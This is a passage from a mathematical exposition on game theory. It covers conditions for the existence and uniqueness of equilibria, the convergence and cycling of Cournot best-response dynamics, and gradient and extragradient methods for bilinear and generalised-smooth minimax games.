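A firm that produces more than A − c, which is 12 in the example, loses money whatever the others do, because total output is at least its own output. If firms are restricted to outputs from 0 to 12, payoffs are continuous and concave in a firm's own output, so the theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees an equilibrium. Every firm could produce nothing, so it earns at least 0 in this equilibrium and would not gain by choosing an output above 12. The equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game.

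### Coercivity

This argument works whenever very large actions don't pay. Suppose that strategy sets are closed and convex, and that payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave in the player's own action. Suppose also that for some number R:

- Every player has an action of size at most R.
- If the others' actions all have size at most R, every action larger than R earns the player no more than some action of size at most R.

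The game then has an equilibrium in single actions. To prove this, we limit all actions to size R and take an equilibrium of the truncated game. If a player could gain by switching to an action larger than R, some allowed action would earn at least as much, so the player could also gain within the truncated game, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

Mathematicians call conditions of this kind coercivity conditions. A game may have no equilibrium even if each player's payoff falls without limit as their own action grows while the others' actions stay fixed. The first section's game with payoffs −(x − y − 1)² and −(y − x)² is an example. It fails the condition above because player 1's best response to y = R is R + 1 for every R. A game can also have an equilibrium without meeting the condition. In the amplifying game with a = 4, the best response to R is 2R, so no R satisfies the condition,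 but (0, 0) is an equilibrium.

*The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) proves several such results for games in which the players may also share a constraint, such as a joint limit on pollution. One version assumes concave payoffs and needs a condition to hold only for combinations of actions with one particular length ρ. For each such combination x, there must be a shorter combination y such that no player loses by switching alone from their action in x to their action in y. With five firms and A − c = 12, y can consist of the best responses to x. No best response exceeds 6, so y has length at most 6√5, or about 13.4, and ρ = 14 works.

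Their proof adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from x to y. Among the combinations of length at most ρ, there is an x from which switching to any other gives no positive total gain. Suppose switching from x to a longer combination z gave a positive total gain. If x is shorter than ρ, a small step from x towards z stays within the limit and, because payoffs are concave, also gives a positive total gain. If x has length ρ, a small step towards z from the shorter combination y also stays within the limit and gives a positive total gain. Both cases contradict the choice of x, so x is an equilibrium.

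Another version of the theorem, for quasiconcave payoffs, does not cover unbounded sets as written. It requires that, for every combination longer than ρ, each player can bring the length down to ρ or less by changing only their own action. With two players, player 1 can do this only if player 2's action has length at most ρ, and vice versa, so both actions must be bounded. The proof only needs the condition when a single player has deviated from a short combination, and limiting it to such cases repairs the theorem.

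### Strong monotonicity

A game can have several equilibria even with coercivity. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave a concavity condition that ensures there is at most one. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, use a slightly stronger condition, which also removes the need for Rosen's assumption that strategy sets are compact.

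Let F(x) list, for each player, the rate at which that player's payoff falls as their own action rises. The game is strongly monotone if there is a number α > 0 such that

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ α|x − y|²

for all combinations x and y. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In its simplest form, Rosen's condition only requires the left side to be positive when x and y differ. If the game is strongly monotone, strategy sets are closed and convex, and payoffs are concave in the player's own action with continuous derivatives, there is exactly one equilibrium in single actions.

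There is at most one equilibrium. At an equilibrium x, no player gains by moving slightly towards another action, so F(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every combination y. If y is also an equilibrium, then F(y) · (x − y) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0, so x = y by strong monotonicity.

For existence, fix any combination z and allow each player only actions within distance r of their action in z. This truncated game has an equilibrium x, and F(x) · (z − x) ≥ 0. Combining this with strong monotonicity gives

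α|x − z|² ≤ (F(x) − F(z)) · (x − z) ≤ |F(z)| · |x − z|.

The distance from z to x is therefore at most |F(z)|/α, however large r is. If r is larger than this bound, no player is at the limit. If a player could gain by moving beyond the limit, then by concavity a small step in the same direction would also be profitable. That step stays within the limit, where no deviation from x is profitable, so no player can gain by moving beyond it.

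The requirement that α be above 0 matters on unbounded sets. A single player who chooses any real number x and earns −e^(−x) has a strictly concave payoff and meets Rosen's condition, but the payoff always rises with x and has no maximum.

In the Cournot game, Fᵢ = Q + qᵢ − (A − c). If two combinations of outputs differ by d₁, …, dₙ, the left side of the condition is the sum of the dᵢ² plus the square of the sum of the dᵢ. The second term is never negative, so the game is strongly monotone with α = 1 for any number of firms. The amplifying game is strongly monotone exactly when a is between −2 and 2, the same values for which best responses shrink. In the Cournot game with three or more firms, best-response iteration does not converge even though the game is strongly monotone.

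### All firms respond at once

Suppose every firm switches to its best response at the same time, and ignore for now that output can't be negative. Let eᵢ be the difference between firm i's output and its equilibrium output. A firm's new error is −1/2 times the sum of the other firms' errors. Each error enters n − 1 of these sums, so the total error is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 in every round. The difference between any two firms' errors halves, so the firms become alike while their common error grows or shrinks. If they all start at 0 and A − c = 12:

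| Firms | Common error multiplied by | Output of each firm | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/2 | 0, 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, … | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 6, 0, 6, 0, … | 3 |
| 4 | −3/2 | 0, 6, −3, 10.5, −9.75, … | 2.4 |
| 5 | −2 | 0, 6, −6, 18, −30, … | 2 |

When firms repeatedly best-respond to each other, their outputs converge with two firms, oscillate with three and diverge with four or more. Theocharis published this result in 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that the economist Palander had already stated it in Swedish in 1939.

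Output cannot be negative, so suppose each of the five firms must produce at least 0. After all of them produce 6, each would choose −6 without the bound, so it produces 0. In the next round each produces 6 again, and they alternate between 0 and 6 forever. Each firm loses 108 in every round in which they all produce 6. The lower bound replaces the divergence with a cycle, so best responses still do not converge. An upper limit of 12 would not change this, because no best response exceeds 6.

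The search can fail even when it starts close to the equilibrium. If every firm starts at 2.1, each firm's output goes to 1.8, 2.4, 1.2 and 3.6, then alternates between 0 and 6. Cánovas and colleagues prove that when more than four firms have equal costs, every start leads to this cycle unless total output is exactly at its equilibrium level, in which case the search converges. For example, if one firm starts at 10 and the other four at 0, total output stays at its equilibrium level of 10. The first firm's output falls to 6, 4, 3 and so on towards 2, while each of the others rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2.

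### Firms with different costs

If costs differ, the lower bound on output can sometimes make best responses converge. In one four-firm example from Cánovas and colleagues, with all numbers multiplied by ten, A = 10 and the costs are 8, 8, 8 and 2. Starting from 0, the outputs go to (1, 1, 1, 4), then (0, 0, 0, 2.5), then (0, 0, 0, 4), and stay there. This is the equilibrium, in which only the firm with the lowest cost produces. Without the bound, the common error would grow by a factor of 3/2 each round.

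With costs of 5, 5, 5 and 2, the firms instead alternate between outputs of (0, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 4). With costs of 7, 7, 4 and 4, the outcome depends on the starting outputs. From (1, 1, 2, 2), the outputs approach the equilibrium (0, 0, 2, 2), but from (4, 1, 2, 2), they all fall to 0 and then alternate between (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 3, 3).

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, proved that there are no other kinds of long-run behaviour. Whatever the number of firms and their costs, simultaneous best responses approach either the equilibrium or a cycle of two periods. There are three types of cycle:

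- All firms produce nothing in every second period.
- One or two firms always produce, and the others produce only in every second period.
- Exactly three firms produce, and they do so in both periods.

Longer cycles are impossible because best responses reverse order. If every firm produces more in one situation than in another, each firm's best response to the first is no larger than its best response to the second. Two rounds of best responses therefore preserve order. If every firm produces at least as much after an even number of rounds as it did before them, repeating that number of rounds gives a sequence of outputs that never falls, and it converges because outputs are bounded. Most of the proof shows that the firms eventually reach outputs that can be compared in this way.

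### One firm at a time

The same best responses converge if firms take turns. Starting from 0, the five firms' outputs after each full round of turns are:

| Round | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 5 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 47.95 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 3.09 | 2.30 | 1.52 | 0.95 | 57.44 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.58 | 2.44 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 59.45 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1.97 | 59.96 |

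The last column shows the value of the potential

Φ = 12Q − (Q² + q₁² + … + q₅²)/2.

As in the amplifying game, each switch to a best response raises Φ, which here has its maximum of 60 at the equilibrium. Φ is also strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so the equilibrium is its only maximum and players taking turns cannot get stuck anywhere else. Parise and Ozdaglar prove the general result for potential games with strongly concave potentials.

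Each firm's calculation is correct if the others keep their output fixed, but when all firms move together, the combined change overshoots. Starting from 0, any single firm would raise Φ to 36 by producing 6. If all five do so at once, Φ falls to −180.

This argument needs the potential. Parise and Ozdaglar use an example with four players who choose numbers from 0 upwards. At first, every player's best response is 1 minus half the sum of the others' numbers, or 0 if that is negative. This is the Cournot game with A − c = 2, where play converges if the players take turns but not if they respond simultaneously. Parise and Ozdaglar then change player 1's best response to 1 plus 1.5 times the others' sum. The game is still strongly monotone, with α = 1/2, and has one equilibrium, but it no longer has a potential. If the players start at 0 and take turns, their numbers at the end of each round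 now alternate between (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) and (2.3125, 0, 0, 0).

### Partial steps

Firms that move at the same time can also converge to the equilibrium if each goes only a fraction s of the way to its best response. Each round then multiplies the common error by 1 − s(n + 1)/2 and the differences between firms by 1 − s/2. Both shrink if s is below 4/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for five firms.

| s | Output of each of five firms, starting from 0 |
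|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0, 2, 2, … |
| 1/2 | 0, 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.88, … |
| 0.8 | settles into a cycle between 0.75 and 3.75 |
| 1 | 0, 6, 0, 6, … |

The lower bound of 0 does not change this threshold. If d is the vector of moves that would take every firm all the way to its best response, a partial step raises the potential by at least

s|d|² · (2 − s(n + 1)/2).

This is positive for every s below 4/(n + 1) unless the firms are already in equilibrium. The potential cannot exceed its maximum, so the moves must shrink to zero. The cycle at s = 0.8 fits the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which also covers partial steps. With more firms, the steps must be smaller, so a fraction that works for five firms may fail for ten.

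Small steps can work even without a potential. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that if a game is strongly monotone and each player's cost is quadratic in their own action, play converges when players move continuously towards their best responses. Their four-player example meets these conditions and has no potential, but play does not converge there if players take turns moving all the way to their best responses.

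### Later research on the Theocharis problem

Palander's condition for stability depends on both the number of firms, n, and the slope, f′, of each firm's response to its rivals' total output. The equilibrium is stable when |(n − 1)f′| is below 1. With linear demand and constant unit costs, the slope is −1/2, so the condition fails with three or more firms. Most later work changes the slope or the rule that firms follow.

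If unit costs rise with output, firms respond less to their rivals. According to *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game* (2023), Fisher showed in 1961 that more than three firms can then be stable. For example, if producing q costs cq + kq²/2, the slope of each firm's best response is −1/(2 + k), and five firms converge if k is above 2. *Learning in Markets* (2021) shows that best-response iteration can be unstable with only two firms if demand is isoelastic, meaning that a 1% rise in output always lowers the price by the same percentage. Earlier simulations of that model suggest that instability appears as the firms' costs become more unequal.

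The 2023 paper on ambiguity aversion studies two firms that are unsure about demand and prepare for the worst case. It finds chaotic behaviour, which is irregular and never settles into a cycle. The argument that rules out long cycles doesn't apply here because the firms' best responses don't always fall as the rival's output rises.

In other models, firms can follow different decision rules. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) lets firms switch between best responses to the previous round and more sophisticated rules, with the threshold of three firms as a special case. In *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), adding firms can make the equilibrium stable under more conditions if their decision rules differ.

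Cánovas and colleagues doubt that the original result means much for real markets with many competitors. A firm with constant unit costs can grow without limit, so each added firm is potentially huge, whereas markets with many firms usually consist of small ones with limited capacity. They also expect firms to notice quickly that everyone stops producing every second period. These objections weaken the result as a prediction about firms, but simultaneous best responses can still fail to converge when used as an algorithm.

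### How often best responses cycle

In a finite game where every best response is unique, players who take turns playing best responses always end in a cycle. A pure-strategy equilibrium is the shortest such cycle, in which neither player changes action. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies how common longer cycles are in two-player games with n actions per player and random payoffs.

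In a random game with ten actions per player, the expected number of equilibria in single actions is 1 if the two players' payoffs are independent, about 5.3 if they are identical, and about 0.0001 if the game is zero-sum. With identical payoffs, every cycle is an equilibrium, because the common payoff is a potential. With independent or zero-sum payoffs, the expected number of cycles grows like half the natural logarithm of n, the number of actions per player, and the longest cycle has length on the order of √n.

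Whether players reach an equilibrium also depends on the order in which they move. Karelas and colleagues cite results showing that in large random games, players who move in a fixed rotation rarely reach an equilibrium in which each plays a single action, even if there is one. If the order is random and there are many players, they usually reach one. A fixed rotation works in the Cournot game because the game has a potential function.

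Simultaneous best responses can fail to converge even in a game with a potential. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that two players with many actions quickly reach a cycle of length two. In this cycle, one player uses an action from one equilibrium while the other uses an action from a different one, and then both switch. With three or more players, their simulations usually converged quickly to an equilibrium. In the Cournot game, by contrast, adding firms makes convergence harder.

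Players can also escape cycles by making moves that are not best responses. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) study sequences in which a player who is already best responding keeps the same strategy, while the others may switch to any strategy. They prove that in every finite game, some such sequence leads from any starting point to an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Their construction first gets as many players as possible to a position where they are not best responding, because those players are free to move. The theorem shows only that such a sequence exists, so players would still need a rule for finding it.

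## Multiplying two numbers: gradient methods that spiral outward

Player 1 chooses a real number x, player 2 chooses a real number y, and player 1 pays player 2 the amount xy. In the Cournot game, strong monotonicity guaranteed that simultaneous gradient steps led to the equilibrium if they were small enough. This game is not strongly monotone, and simultaneous gradient steps of any size move the players away from the equilibrium.

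Unless y is 0, player 1 can lower the payment without limit by choosing an ever larger x of the opposite sign. Player 1 therefore has a best response only to y = 0, against which every x is equally good. Likewise, player 2 has a best response only to x = 0, so (0, 0) is the only equilibrium without mixing. Mixed strategies that average 0 also form equilibria. For example, player 1 can choose 1 or −1 with equal probability while player 2 does the same with 5 and −5.

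The polynomial game on the whole line had near-equilibria but no equilibrium. This game has an equilibrium at (0, 0), but the pairs close to it are not near-equilibria. At (0.001, 0.001), player 1 can receive 1,000 by switching to x = −1,000,000, and any larger amount by making x more negative, so the pair is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε. The same is true of every pair except (0, 0), because player 1 can gain without limit if y is not 0, and player 2 can if x is not 0.

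Studying algorithms for such games therefore requires a different measure of error. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) uses a restricted gap, which adds up what the players could gain by deviating within a bounded region that contains an equilibrium. If players can switch only to numbers between −B and B, the restricted gap at (x, y) is B(|x| + |y|). For B = 10, the gap at (0.001, 0.001) is 0.02. Another common measure is the size of the gradient, which here equals the distance from (0, 0).

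### Steps that spiral outward

A player's gradient is the rate at which the payment changes with that player's own number. It is y for player 1 and x for player 2. If both players move at the same time with step size η, the new numbers are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

The move (−ηy, ηx) is at right angles to the line from (0, 0) to (x, y), and it is η times as long as that line. By Pythagoras' theorem,

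x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, and the players go round the equilibrium once every 63 steps. After 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far away as when they started.

Smaller steps slow the spiral, but the distance never falls, even if η shrinks from step to step. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) used this game to explain why training can oscillate. Many later papers on the game also come from research on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other.

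If the players take turns, player 2 responds to the new x instead of the old one, so y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity

x² + y² − ηxy

then stays exactly the same from round to round. For η below 2 this equation describes an ellipse, so the players' numbers stay bounded but do not approach (0, 0). From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from (0, 0) always stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) and *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) both make the small error of including η = 2 in the range where the numbers stay bounded. From (1, 0) with η = 2, the players move to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and (−7, −8), and the numbers keep growing.

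*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) proves that no schedule of nonnegative step sizes makes plain gradient steps converge in this game, even if the players use different sizes. The paper's schedule includes negative steps. In one round player 1 takes a step of size h and player 2 a step of size −h, and in the next round they swap. The first-order movements cancel, and the two rounds multiply both numbers by 1 − h². With h = 1, the players reach (0, 0) in two rounds from any starting point. The schedule is useful as an algorithm, but it does not describe how opponents would behave, because in every round one of them moves against their own interest.

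### Looking ahead before moving

Korpelevich (1976), in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, had already noted that the gradient method fails on games like this one, and proposed a remedy. In the extragradient method, the players first calculate where a gradient step would take them. They then return to their starting point and take a step using the gradient at the look-ahead point. In the multiplication game this gives

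x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The terms with η² pull both numbers towards 0. The squared distance from (0, 0) is now multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Distance from (0, 0) after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 145 |
| Taking turns | Between 0.976 and 1.026 |
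| Negative steps, h = 0.1 | 0.0066 |
| Extragradient | 0.0069 |

Each extragradient step needs two gradients. Gidel and colleagues save one of them by reusing the gradient from the previous look-ahead point.

Korpelevich's proof covers every monotone game whose gradient is Lipschitz, provided that the game has an equilibrium and the strategy sets are closed and convex. With F defined as in the Cournot section, F(u) is (y, −x) in this game, and monotonicity is the strong monotonicity condition with α = 0:

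(F(u) − F(v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0.

In the multiplication game the left side is always 0, so the game meets the condition, but the gradient has no component towards the equilibrium.

Suppose that there are no constraints and that u* is an equilibrium, so F(u*) = 0. Write û = u − ηF(u) for the look-ahead point and u′ = u − ηF(û) for the next point. Expanding the square gives

|u′ − u*|² = |u − u*|² − 2ηF(û) · (u − u*) + η²|F(û)|².

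By monotonicity, F(û) · (û − u*) is at least 0, so replacing u* with û in the middle term can only increase the right side. Since u − û = ηF(u), the inequality becomes

|u′ − u*|² ≤ |u − u*|² + η²|F(û) − F(u)|² − η²|F(u)|².

If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, the look-ahead changes it by at most Lη|F(u)|. Therefore

|u′ − u*|² ≤ |u − u*|² − (1 − η²L²)|u − û|².

If η is below 1/L, the distance from the players' choices to each equilibrium never increases, so the choices stay in a bounded region even when the strategy sets are unbounded. This boundedness replaces the compactness assumption that earlier convergence proofs needed.

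The Lipschitz condition here applies to the gradient, whereas the grid algorithm's applies to the payoff. The payoff xy is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because its slope in x is y, which is unbounded. But the difference between the gradients at two points equals the distance between the points, so L = 1 and the method works for η below 1. It is fastest at η = 1/√2, where each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 3/4, and 35 steps achieve as much as 1,000 steps of size 0.1. At η = 1 the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, and above 1 they spiral outward. If the payoff were 10xy, L would be 10 and a step of 0.1 would be too large.

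Korpelevich also remarks that the method generally converges for an arbitrary game with several players, but this holds only if the game is monotone. The amplifying game with a = 4 is not monotone, and from (5, 5), an extragradient step of any size takes both players further from (0, 0).

### Averages, regret and the width of a box

When the players take turns, each step adds η times player 1's number to player 2's. After T rounds, player 1's average is therefore

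(x₁ + … + x_T)/T = (y_T − y₀)/(ηT).

Since y stays bounded, this average shrinks towards 0, and so does player 2's. The players keep circling, but their positive and negative numbers cancel in the averages. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, both averages are within about 0.02 of 0 after 1,000 rounds. With simultaneous steps, the averages do not converge, because y_T grows much faster than T. The pair of averages is about 1.4 away from (0, 0) after 1,000 steps and about 105 away after 2,000.

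Suppose that both numbers must lie between −R and R, and that a player whose step would cross a limit stops at that limit. The pair (0, 0) is still the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. Simultaneous steps spiral outward until the distance from (0, 0) reaches R. After that, the distance never falls below R, because a step that stops at a limit leaves at least one number at R or −R, and every other step increases the distance.

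With R = 1, this is the game of Odds and Evens from the first section. Suppose the row player plays 1 with probability p and the column player plays 1 with probability q, and let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The row player's expected loss is then xy, and x = y = 0 is the fifty-fifty equilibrium.

The averages do approach (0, 0) in the box if the steps are small enough. The usual proof uses regret, which is the difference between what a player paid in total and what the best fixed number would have cost against the same opponent. For any fixed number u in the box, stopping at a limit never takes player 1 further from u, so

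(x_{t+1} − u)² ≤ (x_t − u)² − 2ηy_t(x_t − u) + η²y_t².

Adding this up over T rounds gives

Regret ≤ (2R)²/(2η) + ηTR²/2.

The first term depends on the width of the box, 2R, because player 1 may start that far from the best fixed number. The second contains R² because player 1's gradient, y, can be as large as R. With η = 2/√T the terms are equal, and the regret is at most 2R²√T.

Player 2's regret has the same bound. When we add the two regrets, the payments cancel. Dividing the sum by T gives the total amount that the players could gain by deviating from their averages, R(|x̄| + |ȳ|), which is at most 4R²/√T. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, uses the same argument to show that in zero-sum games in general, any algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T produce averages that approach equilibrium.

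This bound becomes useless as the box widens. To guarantee a total possible gain of at most 0.1, it requires 1,600 rounds for R = 1 and 16 million for R = 10.

The bound also suggests that η must shrink as T grows, since its second term grows in proportion to T when η is fixed. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that η can stay fixed when each player has two actions. It studies a version of gradient play that adds up all past gradients and applies the limits only to the total. For every fixed step size, the regret of this method grows in proportion to √T, so the averages converge to the exact equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) studies games with more actions, such as rock-paper-scissors. Once a quantity called the energy is large enough, every later strategy assigns probability zero to some action. It is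 still not known whether every fixed step size also gives regret of order √T in these games.

On the whole line there is usually no best fixed number to compare with, as Bailey and colleagues point out, so they prove a bound for each fixed number u. If the players take turns and player 1 uses gradient steps, player 1's regret against u is at most (u − x₀)²/η, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does. (Their definition counts each of the opponent's numbers twice, because player 1 faces it both before and after moving.) With x₀ = 5 and η = 0.1, this bound is 250 for u = 0 and about 9.9 million for u = 1,000. To solve zero-sum games on unbounded sets, *Unconstrained Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2023) also uses bounds that depend on the comparison number.

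### Gradients that grow too quickly

Suppose player 1 instead pays

xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

The new terms penalise each player for choosing a large number. Each player now has a best response to any number the other chooses. It is the cube root of −y for player 1 and the cube root of x for player 2. The pair (0, 0) is still an equilibrium, and pairs close to it are now ε-equilibria. At (0.001, 0.001), neither player can gain more than 0.00008 by switching to another number.

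The game has become easier for the players but harder for gradient methods with a fixed step. Player 1's gradient is now y + x³ and player 2's is x − y³. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1 from x = 5 and y = 0:

| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | −7.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 34.6 | −0.26 |
| 3 | −4,121 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 7.0 × 10⁹ | −412 |

The penalty pushes x back towards 0, but each step overshoots by more than the last. The extragradient method fails in the same way, moving x from 5 to 47 and then to about 10¹¹.

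The gradient is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because its slope in x is 3x², which grows without bound. A safe extragradient step would have to be below about 1/75 at x = 5, where the slope is 75, and below about 1/7,500 at x = 50, so no fixed step works from every starting point. From x = 4 and y = 0, simultaneous steps of 0.1 stay bounded but do not converge. They settle into a cycle about 0.26 from (0, 0), where the penalty balances the outward spiral.

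Generalised smoothness replaces the fixed constant L with a limit that can grow with the gradient. In its simplest form, for differentiable F, it requires

(steepest slope of F at u) ≤ L₀ + L₁|F(u)|.

Setting L₁ = 0 gives the Lipschitz condition back. Choudhury and Loizou (2025), in *Extragradient Method for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems*, show that a family of games including this one satisfies the condition. Their formula gives L₀ = 9 and L₁ ≈ 3.7 as one valid choice here. They then use the extragradient method with the step size

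η = 0.45/(L₀ + L₁|F(u)|),

which is small where the gradient is large. At (5, 0) it is about 0.00095, and x moves only from 5 to about 4.89. Near (0, 0) it rises to 0.05. However large the gradient is, the look-ahead point is never more than 0.45/3.7, or about 0.12, from the current one.

Choudhury and Loizou prove that the smallest gradient in K steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. Their first bound contains the factor e^(L₁D), where D is the starting distance from the equilibrium. For a start at (5, 0), this factor is about 100 million. A refined proof removes the factor by showing that the gradient must eventually become small, after which the steps are no longer tiny.

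They also tested the method on a related game with cubic penalties and several variables per player. Among fixed step sizes that were powers of ten, 0.00001 worked best, and the method diverged with larger ones. Most of the adaptive versions did better. Their steps started smaller than the fixed step and later became larger.

These results apply only when the players can choose any real numbers. Greenberg and Loizou (2026), in *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities*, extend them to monotone games with closed and convex strategy sets, bounded or not. The restricted gap of the averaged choices shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With constraints, the gradient at the equilibrium need not be 0, so the refined proof does not work and the bound still grows exponentially with the starting distance. Greenberg and Loizou also give a version for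 unknown L₀ and L₁, which shortens each trial step until the look-ahead changes the gradient by a small enough amount.

Chu, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Parameter-Free Adaptive Extragradient Methods for Generalized-Smooth Variational Inequalities*, avoid both the constants and the repeated trials. After each move, their method calculates the next step size from how much the gradient just changed and how large it is now. The convergence proof requires a pull towards equilibrium of the form

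F(u) · (u − u*) ≥ μ·|u − u*|^p

for some μ > 0 and p > 0. (If there are several equilibria, the distance on the right is to the nearest one.) In the game with fourth powers, the left side is x⁴ + y⁴, which is at least half the fourth power of the distance. The condition therefore holds with p = 4, and the squared distance shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The original multiplication game has no such pull, because the left side is always 0, so the theorem does not cover it.

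The method is also sensitive to its first step size, which the user must choose even though the method is called "parameter-free". The rule allows step size k + 1 to be at most 1 + 1/k² times step size k. The product of these factors is about 3.7, so the step size can never grow by more than that factor over the whole run. From (5, 0) with a first step size of 0.1, x jumps to 47, where the gradient is about 105,000. The rule then sets the step size to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. The method still converges, but it needs more than 100 million steps to bring x back to 5.

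### Convergence of the final choices

Many guarantees apply to the average of the points an algorithm visits, or to the best of those points. An average can lose useful properties of the individual points, such as having many entries equal to 0, and the best point may be hard to identify when gradients are noisy. Recent papers therefore study the last iterate, the point where the algorithm stops.

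Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove that the last iterate of an adaptive extragradient method converges even if the gradient is only locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has a Lipschitz constant near each point but not necessarily one that works everywhere. Every polynomial payoff has a locally Lipschitz gradient, so the result covers the multiplication game on the whole line, with or without the fourth powers. For unconstrained games, the size of the gradient after T steps shrinks faster than 1/√T. The algorithm finds its step sizes by trial, without needing to know a Lipschitz constant or the width of the strategy sets.

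Noise makes the problem harder. Suppose that each gradient calculation in the multiplication game includes a random error with mean 0 and variance σ². For a fixed step size η below 1, the average squared distance from (0, 0) under the extragradient method approaches

σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²).

This is close to σ² no matter how small η is. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise, but they weaken the pull towards (0, 0) by the same factor.

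Zheng and colleagues solve this by adding τx²/2 − τy²/2 to the payment, which makes the game strongly monotone. If η is much smaller than τ, the average squared distance in the multiplication game falls to roughly ησ²/(2τ). However, the extra terms can move the equilibrium. For example, with the payment (x − 3)(y − 3), τ = 0.1 would move the equilibrium from (3, 3) to about (3.27, 2.67). The method must therefore reduce τ as well as η, but not so quickly that the noise dominates.

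If the number of steps T is known in advance, the restricted gap of the last iterate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so cutting the gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps. If T is unknown, the rate is T^(−1/5), and the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many. Neither result requires bounded strategy sets. When there are no constraints, the size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) with the extragradient version, even if T is unknown.

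*Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) also studies the case of unknown T. It improves on an earlier bound for bounded strategy sets, which after t rounds is proportional to

D(LD + U + σ)·t^(−1/5),

where D is the largest distance between two combinations of actions and U is the largest gradient. In the multiplication game on a box, both D and U are proportional to R, so this bound also grows with R² when there is no noise. The newer method can handle unbounded sets as well, although the paper assumes compact ones when it applies the method to games.
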